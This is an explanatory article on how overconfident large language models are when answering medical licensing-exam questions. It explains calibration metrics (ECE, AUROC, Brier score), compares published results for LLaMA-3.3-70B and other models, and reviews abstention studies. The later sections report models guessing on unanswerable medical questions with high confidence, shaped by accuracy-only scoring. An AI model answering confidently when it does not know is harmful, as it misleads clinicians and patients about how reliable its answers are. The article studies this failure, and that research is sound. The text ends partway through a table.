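# Why large language models that answer almost every medical question are overconfident

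## How confidence and calibration are measured on medical questions

Researchers often test large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the multiple-choice exams that medical students and doctors take. The better models pass, but a passing score does not show which answers are wrong. A model that gets 85 questions in 100 right is far more useful if the other 15 come with some warning, and usually they do not. LLMs answer nearly every medical question they receive, and they are often overconfident, meaning that the confidence attached to their answers exceeds their accuracy. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and found a tendency towards overconfidence in all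 nine.

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies an answer and estimates the probability that it is correct. Comparing confidence with accuracy takes little extra work, yet developers rarely publish the comparison. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such comparison in any of them. Most figures therefore come from outside groups, who choose their own questions, source of confidence and metric, so two published figures for the same model can differ for any of these reasons.

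### The questions and how an answer is scored

Three sets of questions recur in this literature.

- **MedQA** holds questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 for the US part, of which 1,273 form the test set. Many describe a patient at length and then ask for the likeliest diagnosis or the best treatment, with four options and one right answer.
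- **MedMCQA** comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects. They are short, about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average against about 117 in the US part of MedQA.
- **PubMedQA** poses a research question and supplies the abstract of the article that studied it, minus the conclusion; the answer is yes, no or maybe. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, had experts label 1,000 of these and kept 500 for testing.

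In PubMedQA, "maybe" is the correct label for 11% of the expert-labelled questions, so a model that picks it has answered, rightly or wrongly, and has not declined. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses "PubMedQA*", with an asterisk, for the same questions without the abstract, so the model has to search for evidence instead of reading it in the text provided.

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Blind guessing among four options gives 0.25, but always choosing the same letter can do better. Always choosing A would score 0.337 on the 2,816 single-answer MedMCQA questions used in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026). Scoring also requires extracting the chosen letter from the model's reply. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) asked for a long answer with the letter in square brackets. About 5 to 6% of replies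 broke the format, and a small Llama model then matched those replies to options, correctly in 92% of a checked sample. These figures imply that about one answer in 200 is misread, which is tolerable, but a less careful procedure would count formatting errors as medical errors.

### Where the confidence number comes from

*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the answer letter and a rating from 0 to 100 in one reply. Others have the model answer first and then rate its answer. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used this two-step prompt with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

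*Token probability* is the probability that a model assigns to its answer, usually to the option letter. An LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, and researchers can read the values for A, B, C and D if the developer exposes them. Bentegeac and colleagues used the letter's raw probability, while Mariya rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to 1. If the four letters together have a probability of 0.90 and B has 0.72, the first method gives a confidence of 0.72 and the second gives 0.80. Testoni and Calixto instead averaged over all the tokens of a long written answer.

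*Sample agreement* requires running the same question several times with some randomness in the output. The confidence is the share of runs that give the same answer, or a number computed from the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they vary. *Calibrated?* (2026) takes the majority answer from ten runs; Testoni and Calixto also used ten and shuffled the options each time. If seven runs give B, two give C and one gives D, the agreement is 0.70. The entropy is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.39, and comparing it with accuracy requires converting it to a number between 0 and 1. Dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from one gives a confidence of 0.42, compared with 0.70 from agreement on the same runs.

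These signals can disagree widely about one answer, so a calibration figure means little without the name of its signal.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the standard illustration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 answers given at 0.8 turn out right. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

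P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is measured over many answers. One wrong answer given with 0.8 confidence doesn't show whether a model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model gets about one in five such answers wrong.

To check calibration on real data, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it, and underconfident ones above it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains. Mariya found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a token probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions and got 65.6% of those right. The diagram shows these answers as one point among several, which can hide how much of the exam they make up.

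*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number and does weight the bins by their size:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the mean confidence in the bin. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, with three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
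|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 60 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.16, and three quarters of it comes from the high bin. Overall, the model is right on 64 questions with a mean confidence of 0.78, so the difference between the two averages is 0.14. The ECE is larger because the model is *under*confident in the low bin, and taking the absolute value stops that gap from cancelling against the others. This also removes the sign, so readers need the diagram or the two averages to tell whether confidence was too high or too low.

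The number of bins also affects the calibration error. Merging the three bins into one gives 0.14 for the same answers. Ten bins of equal width are common, as in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of the Spanish specialty exam, while Mariya used 15. The bin edges also need a rule. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) specifies that the last bin includes a confidence of exactly 1, a value that some models produce all the time. Instead of using fixed bins, Bentegeac and colleagues reported an adaptive calibration error, whose bins follow the distribution of the data.

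*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) cites 0.05 as the calibration error below which a model generally counts as well calibrated, and Bentegeac and colleagues call an adaptive calibration error above 0.25 poor. There is no agreed label for most values in between.

### Discrimination and the Brier score

ECE does not measure whether the invented model's right answers carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. This property is called *discrimination*, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance.

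Suppose that every answer in a bin has the bin's mean confidence. The 64 correct and 36 incorrect answers form 2,304 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,035 pairs, and the two tie in 924. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,035 + 462) / 2,304, or 0.65. This many ties is realistic for stated confidence, because models tend to write a few round numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's printed definition uses a strict "greater than" and doesn't account for ties. Taken literally, it would give a model that always writes 90 an AUROC of 0 instead of the sensible 0.5.

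AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it at 0.65 but change the ECE. A model can therefore do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. A model that attached 0.64 to each of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidences would not help find the errors. Among the ten open models that Testoni and Calixto compared on the entropy of sampled answers, the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC but was among the worst calibrated.

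The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score at confidence p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest at p = q, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The invented model scores 0.24. More than half of that comes from the 15 wrong answers at 0.95, each of which adds 0.90 to the sum before averaging. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.64 would score 0.23, slightly better, so on this measure the model's overconfidence outweighs the benefit of its ranking.

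Brier scores measure more than calibration. A perfectly calibrated set of answers at 0.8 confidence scores 0.16, although Testoni and Calixto describe a score of 0 as perfect calibration. Scoring 0 requires a confidence of exactly 1 on every correct answer and exactly 0 on every incorrect one. A lower score may therefore reflect better accuracy or a better ranking, with no gain in calibration. Published scores also use different scales. Some studies sum the squared error over all the options, which gives a range from 0 to 2 and a score of 0.75 for spreading the probability evenly over four options. Mariya reports 0.806 for Qwen on the English questions in this form, which is somewhat worse than an even spread but would be a very poor score on the binary version.

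### Coverage, abstention and the several meanings of AUC

Every measure so far assumes that the model answers every question. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or choosing an option that amounts to declining, and *coverage* is the share of questions answered. None of the three question sets includes an "I don't know" option as standard, but researchers can still impose abstention by ranking the answers by confidence and keeping only the top part. The error rate among the answers they keep is the *risk*, and a risk–coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage.

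For Qwen on the English questions, Mariya found an error rate of 43.9% at full coverage, 30.8% when only the most confident 60% of answers counted, and 9.8% when only the most confident 20% did. Reaching 9.8% means leaving about 2,250 of the 2,816 questions unanswered. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, was 0.249. If Qwen's confidence had carried no information about whether its answers were correct, the curve would have been flat and its area about 0.439, the same as the overall error rate.

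Coverage has a second meaning in *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of options instead of one. The researcher takes questions with known answers, checks how much probability the model gave the right option, and sets a threshold that the right option would pass in, say, 90% of cases. For a new question, the set contains every option above the threshold. Coverage is then the share of questions whose set includes the right answer. It can be high even when the sets are too large to be useful. In Mariya's test, the Arabic-centred model Jais-adapted-7B met a 90% target on Arabic questions, but its sets contained 89% of the options on average and so ruled out very little.

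"AUC" is similarly ambiguous because it only abbreviates "area under the curve". In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the columns headed AUC contain the AUROC for right against wrong answers, the measure defined above. The area under a risk–coverage curve is also an AUC, but lower values are better, and a more accurate model gets a lower value even if its confidence doesn't help rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Clinical prediction uses a third kind. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* turns hospital prediction tasks into multiple-choice questions and computes AUROC on the predicted outcome, which measures whether patients who had the event received higher probabilities than patients who did not. A good score on this measure doesn't show that a model can tell its own right answers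 from its wrong ones.

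## What has been measured for LLaMA-3.3-70B and for models of other sizes

LLaMA-3.3-70B is a language model that Meta released in December 2024. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and this model has 70 billion. Anyone can download it, so hospitals can run it on their own computers and researchers can read its token probabilities. Four studies measured its expected calibration error (ECE) on medical questions and got values between 0.036 and 0.199. On general-knowledge questions, its ECE has reached 0.681. The model was the same each time, so the differences must come from the questions, the confidence signal or the scoring.

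### The published figures

One of the two lowest values comes from sample agreement, measured by what Testoni and Calixto call semantic entropy. They took 145 exam questions for each of six common specialties, including cardiology and paediatrics, from S-MedQA, which sorts MedQA and MedMCQA questions by specialty. They ran the main experiments at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the output is) and repeated them at 1.0. In the repeat, LLaMA-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 0.774, an ECE of 0.036, an AUROC of 0.858 and a Brier score of 0.112. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.774 would have produced a Brier score of 0.175, so the entropy helped considerably to separate right answers from wrong ones. These figures very probably describe the 870 S-MedQA questions and not the 940 questions from less common fields that the study also used, because the accuracies of the ten models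 in the repeat broadly match those on the S-MedQA questions.

Stated confidence gave the same ECE on MedQA. In *BAS*, which proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence in one reply. LLaMA-3.3-70B got 84.0% right, with an ECE of 3.6%, plus or minus 1.5 points. The paper reports the area under the risk–coverage curve instead of the AUROC. For this model the area was 0.10, below the error rate of 0.16, so its stated confidence helped somewhat in ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

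With the same prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B did far worse outside medicine. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 19.4% right with an ECE of 68.1%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 8.3% right with an ECE of 52.8%.

A narrower medical exam produced the highest of the four medical values. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) used the 300 questions of a 2022 self-assessment exam from the American College of Gastroenterology. The exam is behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen it in training. LLaMA-3.3-70B got 65.7% right and rated its confidence at 8.46 out of 10 on average, with an ECE of 0.199 and an AUROC of 0.563. With about 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the margin of error on that AUROC is roughly 0.07, so the ratings may have been no better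 than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Two features of this study probably made the result worse. Images accompany 138 of the 300 questions, but the models received only the text. The researchers also tuned their prompt for accuracy, partly by asking the model to act as an expert, and they suspect this encouraged overconfidence.

In the fourth study, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested models on patient records rather than exam questions. They gave the models the full records of 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer, and asked 1,664 questions about facts such as the side of the tumour or the year of the first diagnosis. Answering these questions takes careful reading more than medical knowledge. To measure confidence, the researchers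 averaged the log-probability of the tokens in each answer option and rescaled the results so that the options summed to 1. LLaMA-3.3-70B reached 95.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.039. An oncologist had labelled most questions twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped those with conflicting labels, which probably removed many ambiguous cases and made the test easier.

The last column of the table gives the error rate, which turns out to limit how large the ECE can get through overconfidence.

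| Study | Questions | Confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testoni and Calixto | Exam questions, six specialties | Sample agreement (entropy) | 0.774 | 0.036 | 0.858 | 0.226 |
| Wu and colleagues | MedQA | Stated confidence | 0.840 | 0.036 | not given | 0.160 |
| Naderi and colleagues | Gastroenterology exam | Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.199 | 0.563 | 0.343 |
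| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Finnish health records | Token probability | 0.950 | 0.039 | not given | 0.050 |
| Wu and colleagues | SimpleQA (not medical) | Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.681 | not given | 0.806 |
| Wu and colleagues | AIME (not medical) | Stated confidence | 0.083 | 0.528 | not given | 0.917 |

LLaMA-3.3-70B answered nearly every question in the medical studies, largely because of how the studies collected answers. Wu and colleagues told the model to choose one of the four letters. Testoni and Calixto matched badly formatted replies to the options and had no category for replies that fitted none of them. They had checked 100 badly formatted replies and seen no need for such a category, but without it any refusal would have been counted as an answer. In the Finnish study, "Unknown" is a normal option that is correct when the record lacks the information, so a model that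 picks it has not abstained.

Naderi and colleagues asked 48 models 300 questions each, which should have produced 14,400 rated answers, but they could extract only 13,362 answers and 12,307 ratings. Some models did not give a rating when asked, and others reached a length limit before giving one.

An explicit option to abstain might not have made much difference. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), three smaller Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, had this option and used it on between 0.3% and 7.7% of medical questions, depending on the model and the set-up.

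### How large ECE can get

None of the medical values in the table exceeds 0.20, and there is a reason to be suspicious of much larger ones. Let O be the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part that comes from underconfident bins. Then

ECE = O + U

mean confidence − accuracy = O − U.

Confidence cannot exceed 1. The gap in an overconfident bin therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers in that bin, and adding up the bins gives

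O ≤ 1 − accuracy.

If every bin is overconfident, U is zero and the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy. At 84% accuracy, the ECE is then at most 0.16, which it reaches only if the model gives every answer a confidence of 1.

An ECE of 0.5 at that accuracy would need another explanation. The model could be underconfident, since U can be as large as the accuracy. Answer extraction or scoring could also be faulty. If a program cannot read a quarter of the correct answers and marks them as wrong, the recorded accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.63, the ceiling on overconfidence rises from 0.16 to 0.37, and the model looks far more overconfident than it is. Or the questions could have been so hard that the model got most of them wrong, in which case the reported accuracy should be low too.

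LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 0.335 on the 130 speech-language pathology questions in Testoni and Calixto's second set, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and none of the other nine models scored above 0.345. LLaMA's average confidence could therefore exceed its accuracy by at most 0.665 on these questions, compared with 0.188 on the same study's cardiology questions, where it scored 0.812.

The Finnish ECE of 0.039 is close to its ceiling of 0.050, so the model was almost as overconfident as it could be at its accuracy, even though its ECE is similar to the two results of 0.036 in the table. Saukkoriipi and colleagues also report that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.038, which puts mean confidence at about 0.988 and means that almost all of the ECE was overconfidence. The gap in the worst bin was 0.643, but that bin held at most 6% of the answers, because a larger share would have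 raised the ECE above 0.039. On MedQA, by contrast, the ECE was less than a quarter of its ceiling, and about a sixth with semantic entropy.

On the gastroenterology exam, mean confidence was 0.189 above accuracy, based on the published averages. The ECE was 0.199, so O is about 0.194 and U is about 0.005. The ECE is a little over half of the ceiling of 0.343, and nearly all of it is overconfidence.

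The same arithmetic helps explain why stated confidence had such a low ECE on MedQA. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so on MedQA it was between 0.80 and 0.88. In gastroenterology it was 0.85. On SimpleQA it was about 0.87 if every bin was overconfident, which is likely when four in five answers are wrong. The model may therefore have given similar ratings on all three sets, although its accuracy ranged from 84% to 19%. If so, its ECE on MedQA is low largely because its accuracy on that exam happens to be close to its usual rating. The ratings are not completely fixed, though, since mean confidence on AIME was at most 0.61.

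ECE can exceed the ceiling. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier version of the same size, got 95.7% right on the Finnish records, so its ceiling was 0.043. Its ECE was 0.123, almost three times as high. The model was underconfident, with a mean confidence of only about 0.83.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) lists a much higher ECE, 65.6%, for the confusingly similarly named Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using confidence elicited from the model. If overconfidence alone produced this error, the model answered at most 34.4% of the questions correctly. That would be surprising on ordinary questions, since Naderi and colleagues measured 54.7% accuracy for Llama 3 70B on their specialist exam. The table also lists an adaptive calibration error of 49.1% for the same confidences. If the model were overconfident in every bin, both errors would equal mean confidence minus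 accuracy, so they should agree. The mismatch suggests that some bins were underconfident or that the binning went wrong, which can easily happen when a model repeats a few round numbers. Either way, 65.6% is not a reliable measure of how overconfident 70-billion-parameter Llama models are on medical questions.

### Whether size is the cause

Larger models usually have lower calibration error. Wu and colleagues found this across models with public parameter counts. Testoni and Calixto found the same trend, mainly for stated confidence. It was weaker for semantic entropy, which worked well on nearly all of their models. In gastroenterology, the models whose mean confidence came closest to their accuracy were mostly newer and larger.

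The Llama models in the gastroenterology study make it possible to see where the improvement comes from.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.306 | 0.813 | 0.511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.867 | 0.441 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.377 | 0.870 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.547 | 0.838 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.582 | 0.851 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.657 | 0.846 | 0.199 |
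| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.640 | 0.847 | 0.211 |

Mean confidence stays between 0.81 and 0.87 in every row and is lowest for the smallest model. Accuracy more than doubles from the worst model to the best. The larger models' confidence is closer to their accuracy because they are right more often, not because they are less confident. Naderi and colleagues suggest that better calibration may be a by-product of better accuracy.

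The table also partly separates the effect of model size from that of accuracy. Among the four 70B models, ECE fell with each release, from 0.493 to 0.199. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as LLaMA-3.3-70B, but its ECE is slightly higher.

Larger models need not be better calibrated if their confidence rises along with their accuracy, and this seems to happen with questions about medical images. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a text question, and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. They compared smaller and larger models of the same family on different types of question. Calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened in 7, and calibration error rose by 0.012 on average.

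From the 2B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy increased from 0.562 to 0.651 and mean confidence from 0.860 to 0.954, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.30. The 32B model's ECE was 0.307, close to the 0.349 it would have had if it had been certain of every answer. The gap widened for LLaVA-NeXT, whose larger version gained 4 points of accuracy and 11 points of confidence.

The next table compares pairs of models from five studies. The two models in each pair come from the same family and answered the same questions, and the pairs are ordered by how much accuracy the larger model gained. ECE can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the questions and signals differ.

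| Smaller and larger model | Study | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 0.725 to 0.941 | 0.238 to 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | Naderi and colleagues | 0.431 to 0.640 | 0.441 to 0.211 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Testoni and Calixto | 0.583 to 0.784 | 0.048 to 0.040 |
| MedGemma, 4B and 27B | Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 0.739 to 0.937 | 0.156 to 0.193 |
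| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 0.803 to 0.957 | 0.186 to 0.123 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | Wu and colleagues (MedQA) | 0.798 to 0.913 | 0.106 to 0.035 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 32B | Byun and colleagues | 0.562 to 0.651 | 0.316 to 0.307 |
| Grok-3 Mini and Grok-3 | Wu and colleagues (MedQA) | 0.869 to 0.910 | 0.044 to 0.059 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 30B | Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 0.912 to 0.951 | 0.059 to 0.083 |
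| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B and 34B | Byun and colleagues | 0.434 to 0.472 | 0.213 to 0.285 |
| InternVL3, 2B and 38B | Byun and colleagues | 0.554 to 0.549 | 0.227 to 0.231 |
| Mistral Small and Large | Wu and colleagues (MedQA) | 0.800 to 0.753 | 0.114 to 0.111 |

ECE fell in five of the six pairs where the larger model gained more than ten points of accuracy. In the other six pairs, it never fell by as much as 0.01, and in three of them it clearly rose or at least did not improve beyond the margin of error. The exception among the pairs with large accuracy gains was MedGemma, a version of Gemma adapted to medicine. Its 27B model was underconfident on the Finnish records by 0.193 on average, which accounts for all of its ECE. Twelve pairs are a small sample, and several share the same questions, but the results are consistent with those for the Llama models in gastroenterology. Size seems to improve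 calibration mainly by making the answers more accurate.

Question difficulty can outweigh any effect of model size on calibration. GPT-4o, one of the larger models in Wu and colleagues' comparison, had an ECE of 3.5% on MedQA and 73.8% on AIME, where it got 11.7% of the problems right. On SimpleQA, all twelve models had an ECE of at least 49%.

Models of equal size can also be miscalibrated in opposite directions on the same questions. On the Finnish records, mean confidence was about 0.83 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.99 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Their accuracy differed by less than one point, and the researchers computed confidence the same way for both, so neither size nor accuracy can explain the difference in confidence.

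Testoni and Calixto's run at temperature 1.0 supports the same conclusion. The four 70B models had ECEs from 0.036 to 0.119, while the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 differed by only 0.008. An 8B model trained on biomedical text had the lowest ECE of all ten models, 0.030. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model with further training on worked-out reasoning, had the highest, probably because of the temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, the same model had the best average of ECE and Brier score in about half of the specialties.

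Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. On the paediatrics questions, at temperature 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% right and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B had the better Brier score. This is notable because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Testoni and Calixto take the result as a sign that gains in accuracy can bring overconfidence. But the evidence is thin, since there were 145 questions, the difference in accuracy amounts to five or six of them, and the p-value was 0.05 in one specialty out of several.

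Conformal prediction with a 90% target reverses the order of these two models. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B's prediction sets averaged 1.21 options and included the right answer for 96.5% of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B's sets averaged 1.04 options and included it for 87.6%, which is below the target, so by this measure Llama-3.1-70B was the overconfident one.

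## Why models answer almost every question, and what that does to calibration

The usual way of scoring medical questions gives a model no reason to leave any blank. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule causes much of the guessing that language models do. Their argument covers language models in general, but it fits medical exams well.

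### What the scoring rewards

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it refuses, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question, four-option exam and can do no better than chance on the other 40. One leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70. The model that guesses ranks higher, although it has no more knowledge and gives about 30 wrong answers.

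Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof is trivial, as they note, and their argument depends on how common such graders are. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. None of the ten is a medical benchmark, but researchers usually score MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA by plain accuracy, which is the same rule.

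A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner picks t between 0 and 1, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so t is the confidence above which a model should answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if p = 0.6 | Average score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
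| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3. At t = 0.5, the guessing model in the example drops from 70 points to 40, while the cautious model stays at 60. A penalty of one third corresponds to t = 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. With that penalty, the two models tie at 60.

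Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to include a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. They think new hallucination tests would achieve little on their own, because a model that expresses uncertainty would still score worse on all the others. Some exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's NEET entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

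In medicine, the right confidence threshold would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, answering breaks even at a confidence of t = c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 when c is four. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider it impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. Their scheme therefore gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, whether it recommends a fatal dose or a useless one.

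### What models do when they may abstain

If scoring has trained models to answer every question, they should keep answering even when abstaining is allowed and correct. Several groups have tested this, mostly by deleting the right option from exam questions.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MedQAbstain. The researchers removed the right option from standard medical questions and added "I abstain", which they framed as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. In some runs they also hid the question, so the model saw only a list of possible answers. State-of-the-art models rarely abstained, even when they had no question to answer and so no option could be right.

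MedAbstain, the similarly named benchmark from *Knowing When to Abstain*, keeps the correct answer among the options. It takes questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and presents each in four versions, with or without an abstention option and with or without details needed for the answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to delete those details. They counted abstentions and also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target.

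Adding the abstention option generally enlarged the sets more than deleting details did, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. The researchers conclude that the option makes models more sensitive to uncertainty, but part of the effect may arise because the extra option is one more answer that the set can include. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often models abstained, and larger models were not consistently better at abstaining.

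How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the abstention option is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult real cases from the Clinical Challenges series in the medical journal JAMA. On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time.

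Several smaller models chose "None of the Above" less often than the 25% expected from picking at random. A model that always picks the most plausible medical term would never choose that option, so the low rate doesn't have to come from a specific bias against abstaining.

In another test, Guo, Yan and colleagues offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" as options, and told models to choose "I don't know" if they weren't certain. On average, models chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the question set, and a wrong medical answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

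The paper also defines a "humility deficit", which is accuracy on ordinary questions minus the abstention rate when the right option is missing. The deficit grows with model size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, but it can grow just because larger models get more ordinary questions right, even if they abstain as often as smaller ones. The paper's discussion says GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but that is false for "None of the Above", where GPT-4o abstained less.

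In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose it for 38.2% of questions, GPT-4o mini for 36.8%, Mistral-7B for 23.8%, GPT-5 for 19.2% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 15.6%. The Llama figures need some caution because the paper lists wrong answers on 79.8% of questions but *confident* wrong answers on 82.8%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same replies.

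In the same study, the researchers also kept the correct option and added warnings to the question. The strongest warning said that the information might not be enough to make a diagnosis with certainty. Mean stated confidence never fell by more than about 0.04, which the researchers count as a failure to register uncertainty. But the questions were as complete as before, so a model was not obviously wrong to ignore the warning.

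Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) report the highest abstention rates, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the right option from half of a set of questions drawn from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools. The models were given all the questions in shuffled order and could abstain by returning an empty choice. Under the basic prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 still chose an option on about 70% of the unanswerable questions on average.

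A stricter prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident in one option, on the grounds that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. The average fell to about 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it lost accuracy on the answerable half. The other four models lost only about one percentage point there.

The table gives abstention rates, so higher is better in every row except the MedAbstain one, where the right answer was still available.

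| Study | Change to the question | Way to abstain | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Right option removed, question sometimes hidden | "I abstain" | Rare |
| *Knowing When to Abstain* | Right option kept, details sometimes removed | Added option | 0.3–7.7% (three small Llama models) |
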